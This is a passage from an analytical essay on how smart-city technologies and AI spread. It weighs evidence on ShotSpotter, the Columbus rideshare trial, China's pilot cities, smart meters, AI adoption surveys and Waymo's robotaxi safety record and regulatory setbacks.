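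Chicago switched its sensors off in September 2024. UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* found that police then reached the most urgent emergencies 4.2 minutes faster in areas that used to have them. This is much weaker evidence than Topper and Ferrazares' result, which it seems to mirror, because the analysis compares the six months before the switch-off with the six months after. That sets spring and summer against autumn and winter, when police are usually less busy. SoundThinking, the vendor, objects in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* that the comparison is descriptive, not causal. SoundThinking has an obvious interest in the matter, but it is right about that, and the report's author has told a council committee that the study was not meant to "establish definitive causation", according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over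 shot detection report* (2026).

Gunshot detection spread despite procurement rules and loud privacy opposition. It had some advantages that integrated projects lack: one department wanted it, the vendor installed and ran everything for an annual fee, and it hardly had to connect to older city systems. It did not need proof of benefit to spread. New York's police expanded coverage from about 15 square miles to 90 without ever comparing response times for alerts with those for emergency calls.

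The frictions mattered more once ShotSpotter had become controversial. New York City's comptroller refused to register an extension of the city's ShotSpotter contract, arguing that it broke procurement rules (*Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*). In Chicago, the search for a replacement has stalled in the procurement department (ABC7 Chicago, *Chicago's search for ShotSpotter replacement stalls amid delays from Procurement Department*). But Mayor Brandon Johnson, who campaigned against ShotSpotter, calls it "junk technology", and one alderman has challenged him to admit that he no longer wants a new system. Some of what surveys record as procurement delays may be unannounced political decisions.

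### A randomised trial in Columbus

The signals and microphones were not assigned to places at random, so the places that got them may have differed from the rest in ways that no comparison can fully correct. One project in the Smart Columbus programme avoided this problem. *Access to rideshare and satisfaction, prenatal healthcare utilisation, and preterm delivery* (Lynch, Conroy and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial that randomly assigned 143 pregnant women to one of two transport services. All lived in the county around Columbus and had Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. One group kept the usual free rides to medical appointments. The other could book rides on demand through an app, including trips to a grocery store, food bank or pharmacy.

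About 84 percent of the women who had the new service were satisfied with their transport, against 69 percent of the others. The researchers found no meaningful difference in how many women received adequate prenatal care or gave birth early, but the trial was too small to settle either question. The estimated effect on early births was a fall of about 4 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 17 points to a rise of 9, which includes both a large benefit and a considerable harm. A trial would need about 2,000 women to detect a fall from, say, 14 to 10 percent with reasonable reliability.

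The city described the same project more favorably. Smart Columbus claims that it increased doctor visits "significantly", with the median number of trips rising from two to 19. But that median counts rides rather than doctor visits. A woman whose sister used to drive her to the clinic would take many more rides under the new service without seeing a doctor any more often. The two accounts are therefore compatible, but a city that counted only rides would have reported a major success.

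Chaiyachati, Hubbard and Yeager (2018), in *Association of rideshare-based transportation services and missed primary care appointments*, similarly found that few Medicaid patients took up an offer of rides and that the offer did not reduce missed appointments. *Transportation Barriers to Prenatal Care Among Black/African Americans* covers nine studies, of which only the Columbus trial is randomised, so the evidence for this kind of service is limited even though the idea is popular.

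The technology was the easy part of this project. The app took bookings and cars arrived, but an expectant mother may also miss appointments because of her shifts, her other children or a clinic with no free slots. *The Estimated Deployment and Operations Costs of a Prenatal Trip Assistance System* (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2022) puts the project's cost at $1.28 million, or about $9,000 for each woman in the trial, excluding most of the cost of the rides. Technology and the insurers' part in the work together accounted for about a sixth of that, while consultants and the team leading the study accounted for well over half. Better AI could have made the software cheaper and improved the scheduling of cars, but the saving would have been modest.

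Columbus did not continue the service after its 20 months. Smart Columbus reported in 2021 that the insurers that took part had begun to offer app booking and more same-day rides to their own members. The pilot still counts as a failure by the usual measure, which is whether a project is replicated. That measure omits ideas that spread after the project that tested them has closed.

### China's pilot cities

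The trials so far each cover a single technology. To judge whole smart-city programmes, economists have to compare cities, and China offers by far the largest sample. Its central government named its first pilot smart cities in 2012 and added more in 2013 and 2014. Researchers treat these rounds as a natural experiment and use difference-in-differences to compare pilot and non-pilot cities.

Most of the results are positive. *Research on the Impact of Innovative City and Smart City Construction* (2023) covers 282 cities, 136 of them smart-city pilots, from 2011 to 2020. It finds that the digital economy developed further in cities that were both smart-city pilots and part of a separate national programme for innovation. The estimate combines the effects of both policies, so it does not isolate the contribution of smart-city technology such as sensors.

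Other economists have studied green total-factor productivity, which measures how much a city produces from its labour, capital and energy after counting pollution against it. An analysis of 233 cities from 2004 to 2019 found that becoming a smart city raised it significantly. Another, of 278 cities from 2007 to 2020, found that the policy improved cities' capacity for innovation but that its effect on green productivity was unstable and sometimes insignificant. The two teams studied the same policy with similar methods. Since the result changed with a somewhat different set of cities and years, the effect on green productivity is probably small, if it exists.

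The main difficulty is that Beijing did not choose the pilots at random. Cities with capable officials and growing technology industries were more likely to apply and to be good candidates, and they were also more likely to pull ahead anyway. Difference-in-differences assumes that the two groups would have changed in parallel without the policy, even if they started at different levels. Suppose that a pilot city's score on some index rises from 100 to 130 in five years, while a comparison city's rises from 80 to 100. The estimated effect of the policy is 10 points. But if the pilot city was already gaining two points a year on the other before the policy began, that trend accounts for all 10. The estimate also depends on the units. In percentage terms, the pilot city's score grew by 30 percent and the other's by 25, so the estimated effect is only 5 percentage points.

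Researchers can test for this by checking whether the groups moved in parallel before the policy, which requires data from well before it began. A sample that begins in 2011 has only one earlier year for cities that became pilots in 2012. A second problem is that pilots may affect their neighbours. If a smart city attracts software firms from a nearby comparison city, the pilot's score rises and the comparison city's falls, so the method counts the move twice.

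The studies of China's pilots are poor evidence about whether linked urban systems work, because "digital economy" and "green productivity" are only distantly related to what a control room does. The pilots may still have achieved something. Pittsburgh's researchers measured how long drivers waited at traffic lights, whereas a national productivity index changes for many reasons, and traffic lights are one of the smaller ones.

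### Hangzhou and central direction

Hangzhou's City Brain gives a closer view of what a determined government can do about the frictions. The city launched it in 2016 with Alibaba, the Chinese internet company based there. The system uses video from road cameras and data on vehicles' positions to adjust traffic signals and alert police to accidents. Alibaba reported that traffic in one district, Xiaoshan, moved 15 percent faster and that ambulances reached emergencies in half the time. Supporters also cite Hangzhou's fall from fifth to 57th place in a national ranking of congested cities.

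The ranking is weak evidence, because Hangzhou was also building metro lines quickly and had been limiting new car registrations since 2014. The 15 percent figure is more believable, since it is smaller than the improvement in East Liberty, which used the same kind of technology. But the figure comes from the company that built the system and sells it to other cities.

Central direction helped Hangzhou move quickly by removing some of the frictions. The traffic police already controlled both the cameras and the signals, the city government could tell other departments to hand over their data, and residents had few ways to object. Sidewalk Labs had none of these advantages in Toronto. Hangzhou also had help from Alibaba, which did much of the engineering and had a reason to make its home city a showcase. A smaller city could not have obtained that engineering simply through an order from above.

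Authority also reduced scrutiny. San Diego's objectors forced their city to publish what its cameras were for, and New York's comptroller could examine the police department's records and count the false alarms. Where nobody has such power, a government can install an AI system faster but take longer to discover that it doesn't work. That delay matters much more for forecasts of benefits than for forecasts of deployment.

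### Which failures were technical

Some of the failures were technical. ShotSpotter missed shootings in Manhattan, partly because dense buildings and street noise interfered with the microphones, and it probably raised many false alarms everywhere. Green Light could not handle trams or crowded crossings. Better AI should help with all of these problems, so premise 2, the claim that the main causes were not technical, is too strong for systems that have to interpret noise, video or mixed traffic.

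Adaptive signals are the best support for premise 2, because they worked in 2012 and still spread slowly. Green Light complicates this evidence, since it removed the need for hardware and a tender but has not yet spread rapidly between cities.

Neither explanation fits the Columbus rides or much of the gunshot evidence. The technology did roughly what its makers intended and no friction stopped it from operating, but it acted on a part of the problem that made little difference to the outcome. This is the weak-link argument applied to a single street. If the unconfirmed alerts were mostly false, a perfect classifier would save New York's officers most of those 427 hours a month, but it would still alert them only after a shooting had happened.

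## Adoption figures and surveys

Green Light spread quickly across Boston's junctions but slowly across cities. AI adoption figures depend even more on what is counted. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen 2026), compares three surveys from late 2025, which found that 18 percent of American firms used AI, 41 percent of workers did, and 78 percent of workers had an employer that did. To judge whether AI is spreading faster than smart-city technology did, a forecaster has to choose among such figures and also needs a common measure of speed.

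### The S-shaped curve

The share of people using a new technology usually follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) explains that growth starts slowly because a few early adopters show what a tool can do while most people wait until it is obviously useful and its price has fallen. Growth later slows again because few people are left to persuade.

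The simplest formula for this shape is the logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here p is the share that has adopted by time t, m is the date when the share reaches half, and r is the growth rate. The odds, p / (1 − p), are easier to work with because they grow by the same proportion every year. They are 1 to 9 at 10 percent adoption and 9 to 1 at 90 percent, an 81-fold increase that takes ln(81)/r years, or about 4.39/r. A technology that goes from 10 to 90 percent in 15 years therefore has an r of about 0.29, so its odds rise by about a third each year.

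The same technology takes about eight years to go from 1 percent adoption to 10 percent, and for most of that time it looks like a failure. A low share is therefore weak evidence of slow diffusion. Two measurements taken some years apart are more useful because they give an estimate of the growth rate, r.

### Smart meters

U.S. federal surveys found that smart meters made up 4.7 percent of electricity meters in 2008 and about 72 percent in 2022. On a logistic curve, those figures give an annual growth rate (r) of 0.28, at which adoption would take nearly 16 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent.

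That is a long time for a single-purpose device that buyers had unusually good reasons to want. The 2009 economic stimulus paid part of the cost of millions of meters, and regulators generally let utilities recover the rest from customers. Utilities with smart meters could stop paying meter readers, and households did not have to do anything. An integrated project, which needs more parties to agree and often has no obvious source of income, should take longer.

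Britain made energy suppliers responsible for installing smart meters and originally planned to finish in 2020. At the end of that year a little over two fifths of meters were smart, and four years later about two thirds were. Customers can change supplier, so a meter that one company installs has to work with other companies' systems. Most first-generation meters did not, and after a switch someone had to read them by hand again. In 2018 the National Audit Office counted about 940,000 meters that had lost their smart functions this way.

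The remedy was to move the old meters onto a shared national communications network, which took years. Better programmers could have done the technical work sooner, but no single supplier had much reason to make its meters useful to competitors. Adoption figures can also mislead in a case like this, because a simple count of installed meters would have included all 940,000.

### Traffic signals and trains

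Adaptive traffic signals are older than smart meters but much rarer. Sydney and some British cities had early versions by about 1980, yet in the early 2010s the Federal Highway Administration estimated that they made up less than 1 percent of American signals. If they had started from 1 percent in 2012 and followed the smart-meter curve, about a third of American signals would now be adaptive, which is far more than the actual share.

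The difference may come from who benefits, which none of the five frictions fully covers. A utility that buys smart meters saves its own money, whereas a traffic department that buys adaptive signals saves drivers' time and has to pay for maintenance. This suggests that AI for leak detection, which saves a water company money, should spread faster than AI that shortens other people's journeys.

Positive train control shows how a legal mandate can affect adoption. The system stops a train automatically if the driver is about to pass a red signal or take a curve too fast. American accident investigators had recommended something like it since around 1970, but by September 2008 railways had installed it on few lines. That month, a commuter train near Los Angeles passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Within weeks, Congress required the system by the end of 2015 on main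 lines that carried passengers or the most dangerous chemicals.

The railways missed that date, and Congress gave them until 2018, or until 2020 if they met certain conditions. At the end of 2016 the system was running on only about a sixth of the required freight track. Four years later it covered all of the roughly 57,500 required route miles. No logistic curve fits this rollout well, because the deadline determined how fast the railways installed the system.

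Railways run trains on one another's tracks, so dozens of companies had to make their equipment work together. They also had to find radio spectrum. In 2013 the communications regulator told freight railways to stop putting up thousands of antenna poles until they had reviewed the effects on historic sites and consulted tribal nations. The railways eventually met the mandate, but it took twelve years and cost the industry more than $10 billion. Congress had already required the system, so most of that time went to engineering, permits and coordination. A government that ordered AI into every railway control centre would face some of the same work.

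### Licence-plate cameras by subscription

Flock Safety, an American company founded in 2017, sells automatic licence-plate cameras for a few thousand dollars each per year. It installs the cameras, often with their own solar panels, and runs the software. By 2025 about 5,000 of the country's roughly 18,000 police agencies were customers. A small order could cost too little to require a city tender, and the cameras did not need to connect to old equipment.

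The opposition came later, after journalists and state officials reported in 2025 that outside agencies had searched local camera data for immigration enforcement. In one case, a Texas sheriff's office had searched cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. Austin, Evanston and Flagstaff were among the cities that ended their contracts. Only a small share of customers cancelled, and cancelling was easy because the cities subscribed to the service and had no network of their own to write off.

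Flock is a better guide than Songdo to much of today's AI, because developers also sell AI by subscription and run it on their own machines. Flock's record suggests that AI could reach a quarter of public agencies in under a decade. It also suggests that privacy opposition may be weakest while a technology is spreading, so rapid adoption is poor evidence that nobody will object.

### How fast AI is spreading

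*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that in September 2023, 3.7 percent of American businesses told the Census Bureau they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. Two years later the share was 10 percent, according to Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a policy research organisation. The Bureau then broadened its question to cover AI in any business function, and the share rose to 17.3 percent. By early October 2026 it had reached 24.6 percent, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation by the consultant Kent Applied.

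The table compares these figures with older ones. The series for work computers and social media come from Goldschlag. Those for workers and hours come from FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which uses a quarterly survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. The last column gives the time each series would take to rise from 10 to 90 percent on a logistic curve through its two measurements.

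| What is counted | Period | Share at start and end | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers using a computer at work | 1984–1997 | 24.6% to 49.8% | 51 |
| Smart meters, US | 2008–2022 | 4.7% to 72% | 16 |
| Adults using social media | 2005–2010 | 5% to 40% | 9 |
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services | Sept 2023–Sept 2025 | 3.7% to 10% | 8 |
| Firms using AI in any function | Nov 2025–Oct 2026 | 17.3% to 24.6% | 9 |
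| Workers who used generative AI for work that week | Q3 2024–Q2 2026 | 28.2% to 39.2% | 16 |
| Work hours in which generative AI assisted | about the same | 4.1% to 6.3% | 17 |

AI adoption measured by firms is rising about as fast as social media adoption did, but adoption measured by workers or hours is rising at about the speed of smart meters, though the worker measure started from a higher level. Both results can be true because a firm counts as a user as soon as one department tries AI, and most of its staff may take years to follow. The worker and hours measures are more relevant to productivity. All of the AI measures cover short periods, and the survey of workers fluctuates enough that a different starting quarter would change its result by several years.

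The calculation also assumes that every firm will eventually adopt AI, but the Census figures of 17.3 and 24.6 percent fit a curve that levels off at 50 percent, with half of firms never adopting it, just as well. A year later, adoption would be 35 percent on the curve with a 100 percent ceiling and 33 percent on the other, a gap that ordinary fluctuations in the survey could hide. Early data therefore can't show where adoption will stop, even when they show clearly how fast it is rising.

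Physical equipment has generally spread more slowly than software. Factory electrification took decades, and Goldschlag notes that only 12 percent of American manufacturing establishments used robots in 2021, sixty years after the first industrial robot. An AI that drafts reports is comparable to social media, but one that operates pumps may be more comparable to robots.

### Firms, workers and hours

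An invented example shows how one economy can produce very different adoption figures. Suppose that 99 firms have five workers each and one has 600. The large firm and 15 of the small ones use AI. Then 16 percent of firms use AI, but they employ 62 percent of all workers. If half the staff in those firms use AI themselves, 31 percent of all workers do. If each of those workers uses it for a sixth of the working week, AI assists with about 5 percent of all working hours.

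According to Allen, 95 percent of American firms have fewer than 50 employees and together employ 27 percent of workers, while the fewer than 1 percent with 250 or more employ 56 percent. Allen thinks differences in who is counted are probably the main reason the Census Bureau put AI adoption at 18 percent and a survey of executives put it at 78 percent.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper by Census Bureau economists and colleagues, weights the Bureau's survey answers by employment and gets 32 percent. Weighting therefore accounts for only about 14 of the 60 points. The rest must come from the wording of the questions, from who chose to answer, or from how executives describe their companies. Allen suggests that senior leaders may now feel pressure to say they are using AI to become more efficient.

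Managers also seem to miss some of their staff's AI use. In the same working paper, firms that employ 41 percent of the workforce report that their workers use AI for work tasks. In a separate survey, about 41 percent of workers said they use generative AI at work. Both figures could be exactly right only if almost everyone in those firms used it and almost nobody elsewhere did. More likely, many employees use AI without their managers' knowledge, as some staff in critical infrastructure told interviewers. Allen doubts that such hidden use still explains much of the gap between surveys, given how much AI use executives report.

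Business samples can mislead in the other direction. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) states that more than half of all businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. The figure comes from Ramp, a corporate card provider. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives it as 55.9 percent of the businesses in Ramp's sample and explains that any payment for AI during the month counts. Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American businesses, and the Census figure for the same month was less than half as high. Benaich also cites a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular AI use somewhere in their organisation, but more than a third of them worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

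Most use is still light. In the spring of 2026, 39.2 percent of American workers had used generative AI for work in the previous week, but it assisted with only 6.3 percent of all work hours and saved time equal to 2.2 percent of the total, by workers' own estimates. If users work average hours, each saves a little over two hours in a 40-hour week. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 percent of the firms used AI, the executives averaged 1.5 hours a week with it, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

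The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) finds that in more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But at least half of workers use it for fewer than 3 percent of job tasks. Allen reports that about half of the people surveyed used generative AI outside work in November 2025. Consumer use is therefore far more widespread than use in most jobs.

### What respondents expect

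Firms have predicted their own AI use fairly well. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Tina Highfill and Jon Samuels, compares the AI use that businesses told the Census Bureau they expected within six months with the use they later reported. Adoption was at first slower than they expected, then briefly faster, and recently close to their predictions. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Research Spotlight* reports that predictions were within two percentage points on average, though accuracy varied greatly between industries.

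WeWork's *The New AI Divide*, an analysis by the office-rental company, argues from similar data that businesses keep overestimating how much they will use AI and that adoption is slowing. But it reports that national use in July 2026 was only 0.7 percentage points below what firms had expected. Firms then expected use to rise by 2.8 points over the next six months, to 24.5 percent, and it passed that level by early October.

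City governments have a worse record over longer periods. The cities in the European Lighthouse projects replicated far fewer solutions than they had planned. A firm that plans to buy chatbot subscriptions by the end of the year controls the decision and usually has the money, whereas a city that plans to copy a heat network needs a grant, a tender and several departments. Accurate forecasts from firms therefore give little support to a utility's announcement that AI will manage its network by 2030.

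### What respondents name as obstacles

Brandt and Siebert (2022), in *Challenges related to system-of-systems for greening and climate adaptation in smart cities*, interviewed 23 experts about linking urban systems and identified 57 distinct challenges. Fourteen interviewees mentioned data silos, meaning that departments keep data to themselves or do not know who owns it, and 14 mentioned poor communication between organisations. Twelve described organisations that had their own goals and would not cooperate, and 11 named costs. Ten mentioned data protection, 10 staff shortages and nine interoperability. Only six mentioned lengthy processes, the challenge closest to procurement.

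Brandt and Siebert conclude that the main obstacles are not technical, which supports premise 2, but this result depends partly on how they sort the answers. Twelve people mentioned difficulty capturing data, and twelve mentioned difficulty modelling cause and effect. Both problems are at least partly technical, and better AI might help with them.

Brandt and Siebert's interview method also favoured answers about coordination, because they first showed people a vision of many linked systems for managing a city's parks and water, and then asked about the challenges of building such a network. Nineteen of the 23 interviewees worked in Germany, and only six worked directly for a city. Counting mentions also doesn't measure delay, since an obstacle that few people notice may hold up a project for five years and one that everyone complains about for only a month.

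Broader reviews do not solve these problems. Tan and Taeihagh (2020), in *Smart City Governance in Developing Countries*, narrowed 3,928 search results to 56 studies and found that high maintenance costs, large informal economies and weak governance held cities back. Only eight of the 56 were quantitative surveys, and most of the others described particular cities or countries. Most cities in the European programme did not answer the auditors' survey. Officials whose projects had gone badly may have been less willing to reply, so the survey may understate the obstacles.

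Among American businesses that told the Census Bureau they had no plans to use AI in the next six months, 61.6 percent said that it was not applicable to their business, according to WeWork's analysis. About 22 percent did not know enough about what AI could do, 20.7 percent mentioned privacy or security, and 13 percent thought the technology too immature. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* concludes that perceived relevance and awareness matter more than cost or technical readiness.

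The old frictions may still exist. Brandt and Siebert questioned specialists who were trying to build complicated public systems, while most businesses in the Census sample are small private firms that may never have considered AI seriously. A hairdresser who answers "not applicable" has little in common with a city engineer who cannot get data from another department. Among firms with 250 or more employees, the share that chose "not applicable" falls to 42.2 percent, and more of them mention privacy or immature technology. Their answers are probably closer to those a large utility would give.

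People may also give the reason that is easiest to admit, such as procurement when the real obstacle is political. Similarly, a manager who is reluctant to learn about AI could answer "not applicable."

### Offices and equipment

AI use is concentrated in offices. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 39.7 percent of businesses in the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications, used AI in the spring of 2026. The figure was 33.9 percent in finance and insurance and about 14 percent in retail. Transport and construction were among the lagging sectors, according to the NC Department of Commerce. One News Page's *AI use by businesses is small but growing rapidly* reported that early in 2024 only 1.4 percent of construction firms used AI to produce goods or services, compared with 18.1 percent in information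 technology.

Figures for construction now vary enormously:

- Hardwood Floors Magazine's *Houzz Survey Finds AI Adoption Soars Among Pros* (2026) reports that 52 percent of construction firms use AI for everyday business tasks. Houzz sells software to builders and designers, and its respondents probably use more technology than the average builder.
- Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, put the share of construction workers who use generative AI for work at 43.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026. It had been 51.4 percent a quarter earlier, so the series is noisy.
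- NAHB's *Builders’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the American home builders' association, found that 20 percent of builders used AI for advertising and marketing. Fewer than 5 percent used it to operate automated construction equipment.

The home builders' survey comes closest to making the distinction that matters for infrastructure, because it covers particular uses of AI. A forecaster who relied on the Houzz figure could believe that half of construction was using AI to build, when most of the use was for paperwork.

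The change in the Census wording shows a similar division in manufacturing. When the Bureau broadened its question beyond the use of AI to produce goods or services, the share of manufacturers that reported using AI rose by 7.5 percentage points, or 159 percent, according to Allen. That implies a rise from about 5 percent to 12 percent. Unless many manufacturers adopted AI that autumn, roughly three fifths of those using it were not using it to produce goods or services. Bonney and colleagues find that AI-using firms most often apply it to sales and marketing (52 percent), strategy (45 percent) and IT (41 percent), and least often to distribution, production and sourcing. Their data come from about 117,000 businesses, but only around a tenth of those asked responded.

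A later change of wording made much less difference. In October 2026 the Census Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence", "formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence", to comply with an executive order (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The share of firms that reported using it went from 24.6 percent to 24.2 and then 25.0. Reported use seems to depend more on which activities a question covers than on what it calls the technology.

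Public employees appear to use AI less than most other workers. *How many healthcare employees use generative AI at work*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports on a survey of 15,277 people in which 36 percent of public-sector employees used generative AI at work at least once a week, the lowest share among 17 groups. The share was 53 percent in energy and 75 percent in technology companies. These figures cover only employees' own use, not AI in control rooms.

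City governments are also starting with office tasks. Data-Smart City Solutions' *You Can't Build AI-Ready Cities Without Civic Infrastructure* describes a network of ten American cities that are exploring whether AI can summarise residents' concerns, find patterns in public services and tailor messages to the public. A person can check a summary before acting on it, and a bad one rarely endangers anyone. The network's organisers at Harvard still find that local leaders lack the data systems, institutional capacity and shared information they need to explain services to residents. Smart-city planners had the same problem with data, and these cities face it even before using AI to run equipment.

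## Deployed AI that needs local permission: robotaxis and data centres

Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers, while city offices are trying out AI to summarise residents' concerns. Robotaxis operate on public streets under public rules, but need few changes to the streets. Waymo, a sister company of Google and the largest American operator, supplies the car, software, maps and booking app. A city therefore doesn't have to run a tender, connect old signal cabinets or match data formats between suppliers. If the five frictions were all that held smart cities back, robotaxis should have spread quickly once they worked.

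### From one Prius to half a million rides a week

In 2009 about a dozen Google engineers fitted a Prius with off-the-shelf sensors and a PC to see how hard it would be to make it drive itself, according to University of Michigan's *Waymo co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov discusses "prescience and patience"* (2025). Waymo opened its first public driverless service in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. By the end of 2024 it was also running a small service in Austin.

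Waymo then grew quickly, from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, which suggests that at that rate it would probably reach a million by early 2026. In March 2026 it was giving nearly 500,000 a week in ten cities, according to Cheeky Pint's *The 20-year journey to fully autonomous cars with Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo* (2026). Rides had been doubling about every five months, but the next doubling took eleven. In November 2026, Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* counted driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas.

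These numbers are large for a new technology but tiny compared with all American driving. In the five areas for which Waymo publishes mileage, its driverless cars covered about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, or about four million a week. Americans drive roughly 63 billion miles a week. Seventeen years after the Prius, Waymo therefore accounted for about one mile in 16,000, which is still on the flat early part of an S-curve.

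### The safety comparison

Waymo's main argument for being let into more cities is its safety record, which it compiles itself. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they were in 841 fewer crashes with a reported injury than average human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82 percent. Its estimated reduction is 95 percent for crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. The published figures imply about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had 58.

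The human rate comes from police crash reports and state mileage data for passenger vehicles. Waymo weights it towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy central streets have more crashes than quiet suburban ones. People also fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. This last adjustment favours Waymo, but without it the human rate only falls from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.6. Waymo's rate is 0.67, which is still about 74 percent lower.

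The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by car insurers, independently reached a similar result. It reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only those that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 68 percent fewer such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. However, IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, which other companies do not disclose.

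The two analyses differ sharply on San Francisco. Waymo finds its largest reduction in injury crashes there, at 90 percent, while the institute finds only a 35 percent reduction in all reportable crashes, well below its figures for Phoenix and Los Angeles. The analyses cover different years and count different crashes. But Waymo's cars have similar injury rates in San Francisco and Los Angeles, while its benchmark for human drivers is nearly three times as high in San Francisco, so the 90 percent figure depends heavily on how Waymo estimated that benchmark. The cars almost certainly crash less than people do, but how much less is debatable.

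The comparison also excludes freeways from its human benchmark and counts only crashes. It therefore omits incidents in which a robotaxi blocks a fire engine or drives into roadworks without hitting anyone.

### Why a working demonstration was a small part of the work

By 2010 Google's cars had completed ten difficult Californian routes without a person taking over. Public service was still a decade away.

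Rare events explain much of the gap. Suppose a dangerous situation comes up once in ten million miles. A 100,000-mile demonstration has about a 1 percent chance of encountering it, so it will almost certainly look perfect. A fleet that drives four million miles a week will encounter the situation every two or three weeks.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) explains why the company thinks better models alone do not close this gap. It acknowledges substantial AI progress. Waymo replaced many specialised programs, such as those for spotting pedestrians or reading traffic lights, with a few large models, and it uses a model trained with Google's Gemini to interpret scenes such as a police officer directing traffic by hand. That model is too slow to steer, so faster software does the driving. A separate system checks every path that software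 proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it.

The rest of the work is testing, which Waymo does partly in simulations where the other cars react to what its car does. A recording of real traffic cannot show how another driver would have responded to a swerve. Another AI looks for bad driving in the simulations and on the road, and people then decide whether a version is ready. The last of the ten lessons is that neither simulation nor miles with a supervisor in the car can replace miles without one, because supervisors tend to handle problems that the car would otherwise have had to solve.

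This fits the slow view of diffusion closely, but Waymo has a motive for saying it. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* points out that the standards Waymo recommends would favour a company with a long head start. Rivals such as Tesla and Wayve are betting on "end-to-end" systems, in which a single network turns raw sensor data into steering commands. Waymo's head of onboard software told Axios that such systems alone could not meet Waymo's safety standard at its scale. If a rival went from first tests to a large driverless service in three or four years with a comparable safety record, most of Waymo's argument would fail, and the fast view would gain a very good example.

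A large robotaxi fleet can also fail in many places at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a person in a control centre. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that replies came late and stationary cars blocked junctions. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) concludes that Waymo did not have enough staff on duty to answer. It also describes gig workers who earn about $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Human drivers would have made their own decisions at those junctions, most of them adequate. Cars that run the same software and rely on the same control centre can all fail together, and so could identical AI controllers in any other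 network.

### The freeway bar

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco, and that another had apparently tried to get round highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. The department called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety".

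After similar incidents involving Waymo's cars in May, the department imposed restrictions, and in June Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis to stop them driving into highway construction zones. Such recalls are normally software updates, which can reach every car quickly but may not fix the problem. Waymo had also issued a recall in December 2025 because its cars were passing stopped school buses.

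The order covered only California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide, its second halt of the year. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that freeway service had been available in five of the company's 13 operating areas. Potter gives a higher count of areas. The California ban lasts until Waymo shows the department that it has fixed the problem.

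The regulator was responding to a technical fault that one attempted repair had not fixed, so better AI could remove the cause of this setback. Service on city streets also continued, making the setback much milder than the one that ended Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, and the company was not fully open about it. General Motors suspended the service that year and closed it in December 2024.

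### Where the law says no by default

States have different rules for robotaxis, and the most important difference is whether supporters or opponents have to get the law changed. Arizona and Texas allowed driverless cars early on, so opponents there need a new law to stop them. New York law assumes a human driver, so Waymo has to get it changed before it can run a driverless service. Where the two sides are evenly matched, the law will probably stay as it is in either kind of state. California licenses robotaxis through state agencies, which in 2023 let the companies expand in San Francisco over the city's objections.

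San Francisco can therefore do little about its many complaints. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*, mentions traffic jams on 4 July as well as the power cut. One of the city's supervisors has urged California to let residents vote on whether driverless cars may operate in their communities, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*.

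In the places where Waymo needs a new law, it did badly in 2026:

- In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul supported a plan to admit driverless taxis and abandoned it early in the legislative session. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, attributes the defeat to the mayor, the taxi lobby and labour unions.
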